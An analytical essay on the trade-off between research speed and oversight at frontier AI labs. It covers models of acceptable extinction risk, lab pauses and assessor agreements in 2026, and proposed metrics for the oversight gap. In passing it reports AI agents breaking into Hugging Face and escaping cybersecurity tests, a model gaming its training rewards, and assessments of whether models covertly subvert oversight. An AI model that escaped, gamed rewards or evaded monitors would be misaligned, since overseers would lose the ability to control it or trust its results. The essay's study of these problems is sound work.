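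Competition can make companies deploy AI too early or wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A lab could similarly save money by waiting for another lab to test a new monitoring method, but if every lab waited, nobody would test it.

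### How much risk is faster growth worth?

People who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about how much risk its benefits justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how large a risk of human extinction society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called *γ* (gamma), which also measures aversion to risk. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At *γ* = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones values a year of life in the United States at six times average annual consumption, which puts wellbeing at 6 today and the limit at 7.

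In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year society uses it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption, because the expected loss of life (10 × 1%) then equals the growth (10%).

At *γ* = 1, this takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and society accepts a 33% chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57%, and the risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, even at *γ* = 1. Here a fairly small difference in beliefs about risk matters as much as a large difference in values.

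In a second version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
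| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At *γ* = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Raising wellbeing from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 1 in 7, but in Jones's example ordinary growth would have provided part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk. Halving the death rate has a much larger effect because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a risk of death much more directly.

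Poorer people gain more from growth, so Jones expects them to accept more risk than rich people, which suggests they might want less oversight. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) raises the possibility that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If so, a lab's founders might also want less oversight, because they might sincerely think a risk is acceptable when most of the public would reject it.

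Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk an organisation will accept. With infinite consumption, *γ* = 2 and no change in the death rate, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that would be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure is so high partly because the population grows faster for ever when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

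Jones leaves out safety work that could reduce the risk before society adopts the AI, and acknowledges that waiting for it may be better. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while safety improves. He thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

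Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives them a longer expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so they should accept any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

The option to wait leads to much more cautious advice. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, so another year's delay is worthwhile roughly when it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5% of the chance of success. If the risk is 20%, that threshold is 2 percentage points (0.025 × 0.8). If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting also lowers it by about 2 points, so a long delay isn't worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*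 gives a best delay of 8.1 months in this case. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year lowers the risk by 5 points against a threshold of about 1.25, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

By the same reasoning, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a measure that delays superintelligence by a month is worth adopting only if it reduces that risk by at least about a sixth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts everything Bostrom assumes about the benefits could still support a monitoring rule that they think meets this test. Much oversight causes no such delay, because it runs alongside the research or holds up only work that isn't on the path to superintelligence.

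The best delay before launching superintelligence is sensitive to people's values. In the case with a 20% risk, it rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best delay is zero.

Bostrom often favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. On this view, time is better spent on checks before release than on checks that slow the earlier research. But a lab's agents can do harm before any release, as the July break-in showed, so they still need oversight.

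These calculations count only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction. Bostrom notes that work from 2003 found that even very long delays could be justified on this view if they reduced the risk. People alive today also have conflicting interests, because those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

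Personal circumstances alone don't determine how much oversight someone wants, however. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Age gives Haggstrom more reason than most people to want medical breakthroughs soon, but a high enough estimate of the risk outweighs that reason.

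## What have labs, governments, staff and the public said and done about the trade-off?

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for more caution in AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own work. A company gives up little by making a public statement, and many of these calls for caution came while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Stopping a training run or holding back a model delays a lab's work and may reduce its revenue, so it is usually better evidence of how much oversight the lab wants. But outsiders may not know how much the lab gave up or whether safety was its only reason.

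### OpenAI's pause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 18 August 2026 that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. In the statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote that OpenAI needed to meet the right alignment, security and monitoring standards for its models' new capabilities. He wanted the field to agree on standards but said that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), he told journalists that the decision came from a series of observations showing varying degrees of misalignment, rather than from any single event, and that capabilities were improving faster than researchers had expected.

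OpenAI's executives did not estimate how long the new safety procedures would delay its models. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the two-week pause in frontier model training would affect later ones. OpenAI limited its losses by moving most of the affected chips to other models.

The pause came at a difficult time for OpenAI's business. Yicai reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. A company that slows down while it is behind a rival probably takes the risk seriously. Some online commenters suspected that labs might start using safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a good reason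 to stop, but outsiders can't check whether the pause had to last two weeks or whether the runs had other problems.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants governments to make safety standards a condition of further development, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because Pachocki believes a lab can't otherwise stay at the frontier. He says greatly accelerating the research isn't necessarily right for the field as a whole. He also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems.

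That month, Altman discussed with staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

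### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of its research Claude was doing. They argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and society's institutions could catch up. Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprints this passage. Anthropic promised to research the systems that a credible pause would need.

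The call did not commit Anthropic to slow down alone. The company thought a meaningful pause would require an agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations described such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

Anthropic had already made several decisions that set back its work by then, though it described most of them only later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which models train) for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments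 for problems such as broken tasks and reinstated them only after fixing them.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. These changes came before the July incidents and Anthropic staff's public campaign for slower development, so they can't have been simply a response to either.

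Anthropic's public position in August was harder to follow. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents. The two statements are compatible, because a lab can pause some environments without pausing a whole model. But the pause was probably under way when the company made the first statement, and anyone who heard only that statement could have concluded that it had not slowed down at all.

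Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reports, citing the registration statement the company made public on 26 October. Anthropic told investors that strengthening safeguards can delay new models and could affect its competitive position. Customers could respond quickly to such a delay, since around 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for Claude by usage.

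Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. This shows that the company expects to keep releasing models at a steady pace. Anthropic also called its safety work resource-intensive and the returns on it unclear. That wording doesn't show that it regrets the expense, because a prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits.

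In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the public version of the filing as a plan built around AI that improves itself. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and it will accept outside evaluators but will not slow frontier AI development on its own. *Safer AI through more powerful models*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, describes Anthropic's argument that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, even though more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously.

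Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress on 12 September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time to advance alignment. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company said the call to slow down was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research. This is consistent with the essay, where Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. But it also makes the commitment hard to test, because until a lab is able to train such a model, outsiders can't see whether it is holding back.

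In a second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April is one likely example. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company initially gave access only to selected organisations, for cybersecurity work, because of the model's capabilities. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

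### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Each leading lab has a safety framework, a written policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Several labs have kept the option to relax those safeguards if their rivals do less.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. The same day, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, news broke that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted access to Claude. The timing alone doesn't show that the pressure caused the change.

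The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would revise the framework.

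Google DeepMind's condition was broader. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month depended less directly on rivals. Meta judged a model partly by whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model could count as less dangerous if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

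The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse of released models, because restricting one lab's model may achieve little if criminals can already use another lab's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for oversight of research, because a rival's carelessness adds a second source of danger without making a lab's own agents any less likely to break out of a test. Falling behind could still matter if the less careful lab then had more influence over how AI develops.

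Labs might prefer to slow down together, but they disagree about the details. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing on a pace. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supported tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

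### The dispute over embedded assessors

Anthropic could carry out the first part of Amodei's plan without its rivals. On 12 September he committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could check whether it followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) records that Altman called this a great idea the same day and wrote that OpenAI would do the same.

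Amodei wanted the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company's practices matched its claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would go well beyond testing a finished model. For example, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's staff and internal messages in July might have learned that the company had let a suspicious cybersecurity run continue in June.

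On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. thezvi describes the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Access limited to samples from that run; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement |
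| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally; a further eight weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's task covers four claims about research before release: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo finds good evidence for these claims, outsiders will have a much better reason to trust OpenAI's internal work than the company's own statements.

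OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

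thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of the evaluators in Amodei's plan. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, considers METR's task extremely narrow but sees the agreements as a reasonable first step if broader ones follow.

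OpenAI argues that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled rules for such work. It describes these agreements as a first phase. The company has good reason to fear leaks, because its training methods could help a rival catch up and details of its safeguards could help an attacker get around them. A similar fear led Anthropic to remove evidence from METR's October report.

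A fixed scope is enough to test an already identified claim, and it limits how many secrets an assessor sees. But an assessor who can look only where the lab agrees is less likely to discover a problem that nobody has thought to ask about. One compromise would be to let assessors search widely but restrict what they publish. That would protect most secrets from the public, though the lab would still have to trust the assessors.

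Even with limited access, an assessor can publicly disagree with a lab. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and provided little evidence about the overall risk. This public criticism made METR's later, more favourable findings about Anthropic more credible.

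### Governments

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

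How much oversight of research the Accord provides will depend on those standards and on what the auditors can see. OpenAI says that its November agreements, which cover training and internal use, fulfil its commitments under the Accord. Another company might interpret the commitments more narrowly. An auditor who checks only whether a safety team exists would learn little about whether anyone is monitoring the agents.

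On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His administration therefore seems willing to set voluntary standards but opposed to strong, binding rules.

US regulators still have some powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and the safety and security of its products. According to the Indian Express, this scrutiny could force Anthropic to change how it develops, tests and releases models. But the inquiry concerns products, so it may affect research only indirectly.

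Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A lab that sells such a model in Europe must consider risks from the model's development as well as its use. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a model that a lab uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on a research model of that kind.

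### Staff

On 28 July, people working at frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if this became necessary. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The number had reached 1,224 by the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

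The statement had support from management. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone, so signing did not commit their employers to anything immediate.

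The statement also doesn't show what most staff think. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, so even if all 1,224 signatories had worked there, they would have been only 23% of its staff. The signatories came from several companies, and some people who agreed with them may not have signed. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatures were anonymous, which suggests that some employees worried about the consequences or wanted privacy.

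Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than decisions made one at a time, and thought the labs still lacked serious preventative controls.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with much of this and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Since researchers with similar fears can make different choices, the number of resignations is a poor measure of how worried they are.

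The clearest conflict between staff and management was at OpenAI. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

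The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an assessor, and OpenAI could have enforced a legitimate rule in a way that frightened other staff. The public evidence doesn't establish what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI treated them fairly. Either way, the case matters for oversight because external assessors depend on employees who feel free to answer questions.

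All three researchers later criticised the November agreements, which they saw as a retreat from Altman's promise and as making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were discussing this when Altman had already promised employee-like access. As former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, the three have a reason to be critical, but they also know better than most outsiders what employee-level access would include.

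*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of the wider field, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought society should give safety research more priority, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey took place before AI agents did much research, and most respondents did not work at frontier labs.

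### The public

National US polls suggest that most people would accept slower AI progress in return for more safety. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed.

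The question combined AI safety with data security, which many people may care about for other reasons. It also covered government rules in general and gave no length for the delay. Someone who would accept slower progress might still object to waiting ten years for a medical treatment.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults a more pointed question in autumn 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. An advocacy group's choice of question can affect the answers, but these results point in the same direction as Gallup's.

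Neither poll included a question about oversight inside labs. People who want AI to be safe might support monitoring research agents if someone explained it to them, but these results don't show how much monitoring they would want or what they would give up for it. Both polls came before the incidents of summer 2026, which could have changed people's views.

### Investors

Anthropic's public shareholders will have little say over the pace of its research, according to its registration statement. The shares it plans to sell carry one vote each, while a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders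 on most questions, whether they want faster releases or stricter oversight.

The filing also suggests that Anthropic could afford a short pause much more easily than a long one. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, so a month's delay would be unlikely to threaten its survival. But it has promised to spend far more than this sum on compute over the coming years, and it must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it.

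Investors could benefit from oversight that prevents a disaster. Anthropic warned them in a filing that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large for the company to insure against. The filing doesn't show how much investors would pay to reduce that risk, and a vote would seldom reveal it because founders have control.

### What each group gains, pays and has done

| Actor | What it gains from oversight | What it pays | What it has done |
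|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fewer incidents; a stronger case for continuing its research | Compute, delayed models and some risk to its secrets | Paused some training in summer 2026; called off a launch in September; signed agreements with four assessors in November |
| Anthropic | Fewer flaws in training; support for its reputation for safety | Staff time, delayed models and some risk to its secrets | Dropped its promise to pause in February 2026; froze changes to training environments in April; delayed a new model by over a month; promised permanent access for evaluators in September |
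| Google and Meta | Fewer incidents; less pressure to cut safeguards if rivals accept the same rules | Similar costs, of unknown size | Agreed under the White House Accord to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| External assessors | Better evidence and more influence over labs' practices | Staff time; limits on what they can publish | Criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report; agreed to examine parts of OpenAI's research |
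| US government | Lower risk to the public and to national security | Possibly a smaller lead over China | Obtained voluntary commitments in September 2026; opposed robust regulation in November |
| European Union | Lower risk from models sold in Europe | The cost of enforcement, and perhaps later access to models | Imposed binding duties from August 2025, with an exemption for most research before release |
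| Lab staff | Safer work and more confidence in their employers | Slower projects; for some critics, their jobs | More than 1,200 signed a statement in July 2026; at least one researcher resigned over safety in September |
| The public | A lower risk of serious harm | A longer wait for AI's benefits | Told pollsters in 2025 that they preferred safety rules to speed |
| Anthropic's investors | A lower risk of losses that insurance would not cover | Delayed or lost revenue | Will have a minority of votes on most matters |

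## Can an analysis avoid the choice by studying only changes?

Chan and colleagues try to avoid the disagreement over how much oversight is enough by asking only whether AI research needs more oversight than it did before. People who disagree about whether a lab does too little oversight or too much might still agree that a new, less predictable model needs closer watching. The method works well for some kinds of change and badly for others, and it can't show whether a lab has enough oversight.

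### Demand, capacity and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight that the research process needs *oversight demand*. The *oversight gap* is the difference between this and the *oversight achieved*, which is the oversight that a lab actually carries out:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

*Oversight capacity* includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A lab may leave some of it unused to save money or through negligence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had behavioural monitors but did not run them on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents escaped.

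People who see the same records should be able to agree roughly on how much oversight a lab has achieved. Demand is harder to agree on, because it depends on how much research speed and money someone would give up for more safety or assurance. Two people who make this trade-off differently will see different gaps at the same lab.

### How automation can narrow or widen the gap

Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for oversight, though they may spend that time on something else. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to improve other systems.

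Agents also leave fuller records than people do, including logs and written reasoning. Anthropic has a system that searches these records after the agents have acted. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A lab can watch agents continuously, which would be impractical with human staff and probably unacceptable to them. AI can also help build better oversight tools, such as Anthropic's automated code reviewer.

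Demand for oversight could fall if agents make fewer mistakes than people. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. The company expected it to be strictly better within the year.

Other effects of automation reduce a lab's capacity or the oversight it achieves. Agents' results may be harder to understand, for example if they use new mathematics. A lab that needs fewer researchers may cut staff, which leaves fewer people to review the work, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Faster research can also leave people less time to think, so someone who once had a week to decide whether to extend a training run might have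 only a day. If a handful of people can run a whole research programme with agents, fewer colleagues can object to a dangerous decision.

Demand for oversight can rise for three reasons. Agents may make more errors than people, for instance because training has rewarded them for exploiting flaws in their tasks, as happened at OpenAI in May. They also produce more work to check. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Finally, faster progress can make each decision more consequential. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the time between models stays the same, each new model is a bigger step, and a mistaken decision to train one could do more damage.

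Several of these effects usually occur together. Code with fewer errors needs less checking, but the number of changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose about twelvefold between May and September. To keep the number of flawed changes from rising, the share with flaws would have had to fall by about 92%.

### What a lab could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, of which four are especially useful for studying the gap. One is a permission list, which sets out what agents may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each action needs. Demand may be higher if agents can take more significant actions without review. Permissions can change quickly. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products* quotes Anthropic as saying that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access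 to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. But a list gives only the formal rules, and staff may approve requests without reading them. A longer list also doesn't necessarily mean higher demand if the agents have become much more reliable.

Time spent on oversight is one measure of oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs track how much of researchers' time goes to reviewing agents' work, using AI software to classify what is on their screens. Hours alone can mislead, because if researchers double their review time while agents produce eight times as much, each piece of work gets a quarter of the attention. The software also can't distinguish careful reading from skimming. Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for signs of understanding in researchers' exchanges with their agents, such as how often they question a result or change what the agent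 is doing. Nobody has yet tried most of these measures.

A survey could track AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or deploy a model. Staff signing off on each decision would record whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also record how they oversaw the system. The answers would provide evidence about both demand and oversight achieved, but researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

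Small surveys are also easy to misread. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey for its February risk report. An automated classifier avoids some of these problems. Anthropic used one to attribute each meaningful decision in coding sessions to the person or to Claude, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. However, these were ordinary coding decisions, and a count gives a choice of file name the same weight as a choice of method.

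The last of the four metrics is the share of agents' work with defects, grouped by how closely people reviewed it. A lab would take random samples of code changes, data analyses and records of how agents monitored training runs. It would note each defect's severity and whether someone found it during review, before the work went into use or afterwards. Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort of the oversight metrics, partly because people can disagree about what counts as a defect in research.

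### Why the level of review has to stay the same

A rise in the number of defects that reviewers find could mean that the work has got worse or that the reviewers have got better. Suppose that reviewers found 40 defects in 1,000 pieces of work last year and 60 this year. These invented figures fit both explanations:

| | Defects present | Share caught in review | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
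| Last year | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| This year, if review is the same | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| This year, if review is closer | 80 | 75% | 60 | 20 |

If review stayed the same, agents are making more mistakes and demand has risen, but if review became closer, demand is unchanged and the gap has narrowed. The number of defects found after review is ambiguous too. If it rises from 40 to 60, agents may be making more mistakes, or reviewers may be catching only a quarter of the original 80. The gap has widened either way, but demand has risen only if agents are making more mistakes.

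Sorting defects by level of review helps, but it can create a false trend if the lab changes which work gets reviewed. Suppose a lab makes 500 simple changes, 300 moderate ones and 200 complex ones, of which 2%, 5% and 10% have defects, and that it eventually finds them all. At first people review the moderate and complex changes. Later they review only the complex ones:

| | Defects at first | Defects later |
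|---|---|---|
| Changes that people reviewed | 35 of 500 (7%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Changes that nobody reviewed | 10 of 500 (2%) | 25 of 800 (3.1%) |
| All changes | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |

The defect rate rises in both groups even though the agents' work is as good as before. This could easily happen at a lab that assigns reviewers by estimated risk, as Anthropic's Claude Code team does. To avoid it, the lab could review a random sample of all its work the same way every quarter.

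A lab could also plant known flaws and count how many its reviewers catch. This resembles another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, which tests whether a lab's oversight systems would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage the research. If reviewers catch half of the planted flaws and find 60 real ones, about 120 real flaws were probably present. If they catch three quarters, there were probably about 80. The estimate assumes that reviewers catch real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, which may be easier to spot.

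How often people intervene in an agent's work is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that Claude needed less help, but staff may also have been watching it less closely. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention doesn't show that the person understands the work, because someone who sees it fail can send it back without reading the code.

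### When people agree about the change

The earlier model of an organisation's choice can help to test whether people who want different amounts of oversight would agree about changes. An actor's demand in that model is:

o* = (1/k)·ln(kpL/c)

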